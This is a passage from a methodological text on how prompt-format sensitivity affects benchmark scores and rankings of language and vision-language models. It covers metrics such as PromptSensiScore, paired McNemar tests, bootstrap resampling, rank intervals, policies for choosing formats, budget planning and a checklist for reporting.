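The simplest measures of sensitivity are the range and the standard deviation of a model's scores across formats. The range is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of formats tested. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations with ten formats and 4.5 with fifty. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it is better for comparing studies that test different numbers of formats.

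Whether a ranking survives a change of prompt format depends on how much the models' scores vary across formats relative to the gap between them. Rosenthal and colleagues compared small and large models from the same families in 48 formats on V\*Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7%, and the 32B version between 78.9% and 81.5%. The 7B model scored higher in seven of the formats. Gemma-3-27B's score varied by almost six points, more than the 4B version's, but its lowest score (41.8%) was still above the 4B version's highest (36.3%), so the ranking of the two was the same in every format. An evaluator can measure how stable a ranking is by calculating the gap between two models in every format and reporting the gap's range and standard deviation.

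In *ProSA*, a study of text-only models, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the PromptSensiScore (PSS) to capture the changes in individual answers that averages hide. For each item, it takes every pair of prompts and averages the absolute difference in credit:

S_i = Σ |Y_i(p) − Y_i(q)| / C(P, 2), summed over all pairs of prompts p and q.

Here Y_i(p) is 1 if the answer to item i is right under prompt p and 0 if it is wrong, and C(P, 2) is the number of pairs among P prompts. PSS is the average of S_i over all items. With 12 prompts, an item that the model gets right under six of them scores 36/66, or 0.55. An item it gets right under 11 scores 11/66, or 0.17, and an item it always gets right or always gets wrong scores 0.

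In the earlier example of ten questions under two orderings, accuracy was 60% both times, but four answers changed between right and wrong. The PSS is 0.4, while the range of the scores is zero. Zhuo and colleagues regard a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, though they note that some uses need more robustness than that.

Unlike a flip rate, PSS doesn't automatically grow with the number of formats. If a model gives its usual result on each item 95% of the time, the expected PSS is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, whether it is tested on six formats or sixty. The share of items with at least one change would be 26% with six formats and 95% with sixty. However, PSS ignores switches from one wrong answer to another, and a model that fails every item gets a perfect PSS. PSS also can't show whether a ranking will hold, because the gap between two models' average scores can stay the same even when both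 change many answers.

### Paired tests on the same items

When the same items appear in two formats, an evaluator should compare the results item by item. McNemar's test does this using only the items whose result changed. Let b be the number of items that are right only in the first format and c the number that are right only in the second. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the format makes no difference, a changed item is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. When few items change (b + c is small), an exact version of the test treats each change as a fair coin toss.

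*FutureBench* (2026) measures how often language models adopt a false answer. When the prompt changed, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on 22 items where it had avoided it before, and avoided it on 5 where it had adopted it. Its result was the same on the other 875 of the 902 items. The adoption rate rose by only 1.9 percentage points, but the change is statistically significant (McNemar's statistic is 17²/27 = 10.7, and the exact test gives p = 0.002). If an evaluator treated the two results as independent, the standard error could be as large as 2.4 points, large enough to make the increase non-significant.

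InternVL3's loss of 11 answers with the square marker shows why evaluators need to publish results for each item. If 13 answers went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the exact test gives p = 0.007. If 21 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the net loss is the same but p = 0.07. The two accuracies alone don't distinguish these cases. Even the smaller p-value would overstate the evidence here, because the marker and sample were chosen for their effect.

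Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the same test to check whether compressing a language model had damaged it. They calculated that when accuracy is about 50% and 10% of results change, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Even without compression, rerunning the same command on Llama 3.1 8B changed 1.3% of the results, and using different hardware or software changed 2.4% to 2.8%, although average accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points. As with flip rates, rerunning the model with nothing changed gives the baseline.

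Paired tests still need enough items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts on the same documents. The uncertainty in the differences was about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents and 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. Many vision-language benchmarks are closer to the smaller size. To compare more than two formats, the study first used Cochran's Q, which tests all of them together, and then compared pairs with a correction for multiple tests.

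McNemar's test can also compare two models in one format. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) applied it to 462 questions about videos. InternVL2-8B beat Qwen2-VL (p = 0.0003) when the models saw the real videos, but had no detectable lead when they saw a black screen. These two results don't prove that the gap between the models changed, because the gap could be harder to measure with a black screen.

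To test the interaction itself, the evaluator calculates a double difference for each item:

D_i = (A_i1 − B_i1) − (A_i2 − B_i2),

where A_i1 is 1 if model A is right on item i in format 1 and 0 otherwise, and so on. The average of D_i is the change in A's lead, and its standard error is the standard deviation of D_i divided by √n. In the BLINK example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained six answers with the square marker and InternVL3 lost 11, so the gap changed by 17 answers out of 85, or 20 points. If a quarter of each model's results changed and the changes were unrelated, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. The interaction would then be 2.7 standard errors from zero, before any allowance for how the marker and sample were chosen.

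### Resampling items and formats

An evaluator can't use a paired test on two formats to infer what would happen in a third. To estimate that, the evaluator has to treat the formats, like the benchmark items, as a sample from a larger set.

Feng and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original, allowing repeats. They compared the default marker with an alternative on each new set. Because both markers were always tested on the same items, differences in difficulty between draws mostly canceled out of the comparison. This gives a sound interval for the effect of one marker, but it resamples only the items.

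They also divided the variance of this difference by the variance of the default score, and took a ratio of at least 1 to mean that markers disturb accuracy as much as a new sample of questions does. But the ratio is closer to a flip rate. When many answers change, the difference between two markers varies a lot across the bootstrap samples, even if the gains and losses cancel out. At 50% accuracy, a ratio of 1 means that about a quarter of the results changed.

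Resampling both items and formats takes one more step:

1. Draw a new set of items and a new set of formats, both with replacement.
2. Use the same draw for every model, and average each model's results over it.
3. Record the gap between each pair of models.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of each gap is its standard error.

This test only makes sense if the formats are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. A careless-student prompt doesn't belong in the sample of formats, and neither does a choice such as the scoring method, whose effect doesn't average out when the evaluator adds more prompts.

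For the average gap between two models over N items and F formats, the variance is roughly

σ_item² / N + σ_format² / F + σ_rest² / (N · F).

Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 60 points across items and 3 points across formats. With 1,500 items and one format, the standard error is about 3.4 points, leaving out the small last term. Increasing the number of items to 15,000 reduces it only to 3.0. Using the original 1,500 items in ten formats takes the same number of replies and reduces it to 1.8. Once a benchmark has a reasonable number of items, adding formats can therefore reduce the error more than adding items, provided that the models respond differently to the formats.

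### Ranks as intervals

A leaderboard usually gives each model a single rank, even when several models are practically tied. An interval of plausible ranks reflects such ties better. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds one by testing each model against every other. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

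Because this takes many tests, they use Holm's correction. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with the significance level divided by the number of tests, the next with the level divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

On MMStar's baseline prompt, for example, Molmo ranks fifth. With independent standard errors and a 95% interval, three models score significantly higher than Molmo, and two, InternVL2.5-1B and Llama 3.2, score significantly lower. Gemini scores 4.4 points below Molmo, a difference that would be significant in a single test but is not after the correction. Molmo's rank could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 8, a range that includes its seventh place on the trimmed mean. Paired tests would probably narrow this range, but they require per-item results.

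A common shortcut is to rank the models in each bootstrap sample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were truly tied, compared with 98% for intervals built from corrected tests. It is safer to use the bootstrap to estimate the standard errors of the gaps between models' scores, then build the rank intervals from corrected tests of those gaps.

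The width of an interval depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analyzed 15 text-only models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, using 100 prompt variants. The models were clearly separated when they treated the prompts as the sample, but many of the intervals overlapped when they treated the subjects as the sample. They conclude that rankings vary more between subjects than between prompts.

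The ranking is stable for averages over 100 prompts, but it can still change from one prompt to the next, so a single prompt may not be enough. The uncertainty due to prompts is about ten times larger for a single prompt than for an average of 100.

Neuhof and Benjamini also reran the analysis counting a model as better only if its lead was statistically significantly greater than two points. The ranks then overlapped even when the prompts were treated as the sample. This version is often more useful for choosing a model, since a half-point lead can be statistically significant but make no practical difference.

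## Choosing the formats and reporting the result

An evaluator still has to decide which formats to run and how to combine their scores. Three common policies are to give every model the same template, to give each model the prompt that suits it best, and to test every model with many prompts. The choice of policy can change which model wins, as in this invented example with scores in percent.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Average | Best |
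|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 68 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 80 | 65 | 80 |

With format 1 as the shared template, model A wins by ten points. It also has the higher average across formats, by three points. If each model gets its best format, model B wins by ten points. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. A shared template shows how the models do with one prompt, while the average shows how they do with a typical prompt. The best format shows what each model can do after someone has tuned the prompt for it.

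### One template for every model

Wang and colleagues used a single template in ENACT because they think models should adapt to users, an argument they took from HELM, a broad evaluation of language models. The argument makes sense for models that people use without preparation, since someone who asks about a photograph rarely tests many wordings first. A shared template also needs only one reply per item and keeps the evaluator from choosing a separate prompt to raise one model's score. In ENACT, it let people and models work from the same instructions.

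But users word their requests in many ways, and a benchmark's own wording may not be typical of them. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested this on four older OpenAI models with LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks without pictures. The benchmark's own instructions scored higher than the estimated average of many paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For one model, davinci, the average gain was 21 points. Scores from a single, carefully written template may therefore be higher than ordinary wordings would achieve.

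A template can also contain an accident that hurts only some models. ENACT's three-number example answer may be one.

### The best prompt for each model

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TP-Eval*, also base their case on how people use models but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people refine their prompts until they get a useful answer, so a model's true capability is its performance under the best prompt. On this view, a shared prompt understates the capability of most models, and of some more than others.

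One example comes from MMT-Bench, a broad collection of questions about pictures. The original question asks whether a person is wearing a helmet, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65% on it while DeepSeek-VL-7B scored 79%. With a long instruction to evaluate whether the person is wearing "adequate headgear", LLaVA rose to 88% and DeepSeek fell to 61%. When almost the same words were arranged as a question, DeepSeek led again, with 83% to LLaVA's 69%. However, "adequate headgear" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "a helmet", so the rewording may also have changed the task.

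Xie and colleagues automate the search for a better prompt, and run it separately for each model and task:

1. The model answers about 20 sample questions with the current prompt. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts the answers and writes down likely reasons for the errors.
2. A program gives the prompt the score c = αa + (1 − α)s, where a is accuracy on the sample and s is similarity in meaning to the original prompt. During the search, α is 0.8.
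3. GPT-4o mini receives the eight best prompts so far, with their scores and the reasons for the errors, and writes three new ones. It may change only a limited number of words, and the limit shrinks as the search goes on.
4. After 16 rounds, the program rescores all the prompts with α = 0.6 and uses the winner on the test questions.

The lower α in the final selection helps avoid choosing a prompt that did well by luck. Suppose one prompt has an accuracy of 60% and a similarity of 0.95, and another has 70% and 0.70. With only 20 questions, the difference in accuracy is two answers. The second prompt scores higher during the search (0.70 to 0.67), but the first scores higher in the final selection (0.74 to 0.70).

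Across 83 tasks, the average score rose from 50.4 to 54.4 for LLaVA, from 55.2 to 57.3 for DeepSeek and from 54.6 to 56.9 for Mini-InternVL (4 billion parameters). The test has roughly 15,000 questions, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The shared prompts had badly distorted the results on some individual tasks, but the order of the three models stayed the same.

Prompts tuned for Mini-InternVL lowered the scores of the other two models, which supports the claim that the best prompt differs between models. Tuning improved LLaVA on 32 tasks but made it about 6% worse on six others. Xie and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, which is plausible because an accuracy of 50% on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 points.

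A search can also raise accuracy for the wrong reason. When the researchers left out the written reasons for errors, the optimizer produced a prompt that defined option A as normal and option B as abnormal, although the benchmark shuffles the options. Accuracy on that task still rose, but the researchers call the result misleading.

In another task, the model must decide whether two pictures have any similarities. With the original prompt, LLaVA answered "Yes" to all 180 questions and scored 23%. The tuned prompt raised its score to 52%. If "Yes" and "No" were the only options, a model that always answered "No" would have scored about 77%, so the new prompt may have reduced LLaVA's bias toward "Yes" without making it good at the task.

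The best-prompt policy also requires many more model replies. Sixteen rounds of three prompts, plus the original, make 49 prompts. Testing each on 20 questions takes 980 replies per task, more than five times as many as the test itself. A longer search may find a better prompt, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A fair comparison requires at least the same search effort for every model. The case for the policy based on what users do is also weaker, since few users have 20 questions with known answers and an automatic optimizer. The policy best suits a company building a product, which might have both.

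Besides prompts, a test setup can include tools, memory between turns and limits on the number of actions. Adapting the setup to a model can change any of these, so a resulting gain in score does not measure the model's sensitivity to wording.

A comparison also shouldn't mix scores from standard and adapted setups. Suppose model C scores 60% with the standard setup and 85% with a setup adapted to it, while model D scores 70% with the standard setup. D is 10 points ahead when both use the standard setup, but comparing D's standard score with C's adapted score would put D 15 points behind.

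### Many prompts, and how to summarize them

The full study by Mizrahi and colleagues covers 20 text-only models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. For most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's own instructions were not the top three by average or best performance over the paraphrases. The researchers don't recommend one summary for everyone. They match it to the purpose of the evaluation:

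- Maximum performance, MaxP, is the score with the model's best prompt. It suits a developer who will put one fixed prompt into a product.
- Average performance, AvgP, is the mean over all the prompts. It suits a company presenting a new model that people will prompt in many ways.
- The combined performance score, CPS, suits someone choosing a model for a platform with many different uses, where both peak performance and steadiness matter.

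The combined score is

CPS = MaxP · (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)).

On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of only 0.17. Its combined score is therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A steadier model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.50 would get 0.54. In the example of models A and B, the combined scores are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68.

For a given average, CPS rises with the maximum until the maximum reaches (1 + AvgP)/2, then falls. With Falcon's average of 0.17, CPS peaks at 0.34, when the maximum is 0.585. Finding a prompt that scores above 0.585 would therefore lower CPS unless it also raised the average enough. Reporting the maximum and average separately is safer and lets readers weigh them.

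Chance can also inflate the maximum score. Mizrahi and colleagues tested about 240 paraphrases per LMENTRY task, each on 100 examples. If all 240 had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would still reach around 64%. The researchers therefore advise developers to check the winning prompt on new examples.

Writing the paraphrases is less of an obstacle, because a language model can generate them. Human checks found that 90% of the generated paraphrases for LMENTRY and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, were correct, and removing the incorrect ones hardly changed the model rankings. Automatic paraphrases may therefore be good enough for ranking models on tasks like these. In a vision-language item, however, rewording an action or spatial relation can change the correct answer, so a person should check those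 paraphrases.

### Two benchmarks that tested their choice

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compare VLMs with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, including vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. Before the main evaluation, they tested five small models on all six tasks, using four ways of framing the task and two answer forms, a bare letter or a short piece of JSON. This makes 5 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 240 combinations of model, task and prompt.

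The answer form made little difference on average, with scores of 46.9% for the bare letter and 45.7% for JSON. Tan and colleagues compared prompts by the lowest score any model got with each one, and chose the prompt where that score was highest. On four of the six tasks, this was the plainest framing with a JSON answer, which they then made the default for the whole benchmark.

Choosing the format with the highest minimum score across models is sensible when the aim is to avoid severely lowering any model's score, but it doesn't make the prompt neutral. For models A and B, this criterion selects format 3, where A scores 66 and B leads by 14 points. Adding a weaker model to the comparison can also change which format is selected. In LEVANTE-bench, even the chosen prompt didn't work for the SmolVLM 2 models, which didn't produce JSON reliably and so answered with a single letter in the main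 evaluation.

In separate tests on other models, the effect of a prompt varied widely. Tan and colleagues report that, on a puzzle task where the model completes a grid of pictures, a prompt casting the model as an expert raised InternVL 8B's score by 12.7 points and lowered InternVL 2B's by 20.3. Their results table lists the larger model's gain under the expert role combined with a structured layout, and the smaller model's loss under the expert role alone, so the two models may not have received the same prompt.

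The scores are consistent with a test of 79 puzzles, on which the larger model gained 10 correct answers and the smaller one lost 16. If each model answered each puzzle once per prompt, the gain is about 1.6 standard errors and the loss about 2.9, treating the two prompts' results as independent rather than pairing them by puzzle. The evidence for the loss is much stronger than for the gain, especially because the gain comes from the best of several prompts. The smaller model fell to 17.7%, below the chance level of 25%, so some of its replies may have been unreadable.

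In *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025) average each dataset's score over ten prompts, but each model answers each item only once. Their benchmark, MERA Multi, has 18 datasets with images, audio or video. For each dataset, they wrote ten prompts from a kit of 13 building blocks, such as a greeting, a task description, a time limit and an answer format. They spread these prompts evenly over the items and stored each item with its prompt.

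To see whether this was necessary, they fitted a regression that estimates each prompt's effect after allowing for differences between models. They report that at least one prompt had a statistically significant effect in 12 datasets, and none did in four. (These add up to 16, although only 15 datasets should remain after the three they excluded.) With nine comparisons per dataset, a dataset with no real effects would still produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time if the comparisons were independent. If none of the 16 datasets had real effects, about six would therefore show one by chance, so prompts probably mattered in several of the 12 but not necessarily in all.

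Spreading prompts over items also makes the prompts harder to compare, because each one gets different questions. LabTabVQA, the smallest dataset, has 339 items, or about 34 per prompt. The accuracy gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 points from the choice of items alone, while the larger prompt effects in MERA Multi are between 10 and 20 points. If the regression used the stored pairings, some apparent prompt effects may come from differences in question difficulty. Testing more models wouldn't solve this, since every model gets the same pairings.

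The average itself has no such problem when the purpose is to compare models, because all the models answer the same items with the same prompts. But its meaning depends on the mix of prompts. Five of the ten ask the model to reason before answering, so the average combines results with and without that request.

### A budget for five models

Suppose an evaluator wants to test five models on 1,000 items like ENACT's, with three action descriptions (sentences, predicates and emoji), two framings (forward and inverse) and two answer forms (a list of numbers or a choice among candidate orders). This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 formats. Running every format on every item takes 5 × 1,000 × 12 = 60,000 model calls. Running every format on only 300 of the items takes 18,000 calls, and running each of the 1,000 items in only one format takes 5,000.

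The table shows approximate standard errors in percentage points. The average gap is the difference between two models, averaged over the six formats in one framing. Each framing has its own average because forward and inverse items are different tasks. The last column compares two notations for one model, with the framing and answer form fixed.

| Design | Calls | Average gap between two models | Gap in a single format | Effect of notation on one model |
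|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, all formats | 60,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 300 items, all formats | 18,000 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| All items, one format each | 5,000 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

The middle columns assume that the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 60 points across items, with another 30 points from interactions between items and formats. The last column assumes an accuracy of about 50% and that a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong when the notation changes.

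The smallest design, with 5,000 calls, estimates the average gap more precisely than the one with 18,000. It covers 500 different items in each framing, while the larger design reuses the same 300 items. Items vary more than formats do, so new items add more information. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better with a typical format should spread the formats over the items. The assignment should be random, the same for every model, and balanced by the number of pictures per item, so that no format gets more than its share of ten-picture items.

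The cheap design can't show much about individual formats. Each format gets only about 83 items, so a change of notation would have to move a model's score by about 15 points to stand out. No item appears in two formats, so the design also can't show which answers changed or support flip rates, the PromptSensiScore or paired tests. The design with 18,000 calls supports all of these, and it would probably detect a drop like InternVL's 12.4 points on four-picture inverse items when emoji replaced sentences. Only the full design has a good chance of finding a change of three or four points.

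Evaluators often need to compare only some of the formats. Comparing sentences with predicates on all 1,000 items, in one framing and with one answer form, takes only 10,000 calls and gives the same standard error as the full design, 1.4 points. Repeating one format on 300 items adds 1,500 calls and shows how often the models change their answers when the prompt stays the same.

Finding each model's best format requires another split. The evaluator could run the six formats of one framing on 200 items, which takes 6,000 calls, and then test each model's best format on the remaining 800, which takes 4,000. Only the second result should be reported as the model's score. Mizrahi and colleagues describe a search that takes fewer calls when there are many more candidates. It tests all the prompts on ten items, the best 100 on another ten, and only the top ten on the rest. With 175 prompts and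 100 items, this takes 3,550 calls per model instead of 17,500, but it may discard a good prompt that happens to do badly on a few items.

### Training models to be steadier

Developers can also reduce sensitivity to format during training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 text-only multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. After training on all four forms, GLM4-9B solved 19.61% of the test questions in every form, up from 12.08%. Training on multiple choice alone brought little benefit and sometimes made models less consistent. Rewriting only about 30% of the training questions often achieved most of the gain. Part of GLM4-9B's 62% relative improvement came from solving more questions in at least one form. Among those questions, the share it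 solved in all four forms rose by 35%. The test used the same four forms as the training, so the model may not be more consistent in other forms.

### What a report should state

1. The question that the score answers: performance with one fixed prompt, with a typical prompt or with a tuned one.
2. The full text of every template, including system messages and example answers, along with the image size, temperature, reasoning limit and any tools.
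3. How the evaluator chose the formats, how many others they tried and dropped, and on which items. If they tuned prompts, the report should give the search effort for each model and confirm that the test items were new.
4. Which formats the evaluator treats as the same task, and how they checked this.
5. Which items appeared in which formats, and whether every model received the same assignment.
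6. Any exception for a particular model, such as a different answer form or an adapted setup.
7. Each model's score in each format with the number of items, as well as the average and the range.
8. The share of readable replies for each model and format, and the rule for scoring the others.
9. The gap between models in each format, with a confidence interval, and a range of plausible ranks instead of a single place.
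10. How often answers changed when the evaluator repeated an identical prompt.
11. The exact model versions, the test dates and, where the license allows, every reply, so that others can rescore the results or apply a different policy.
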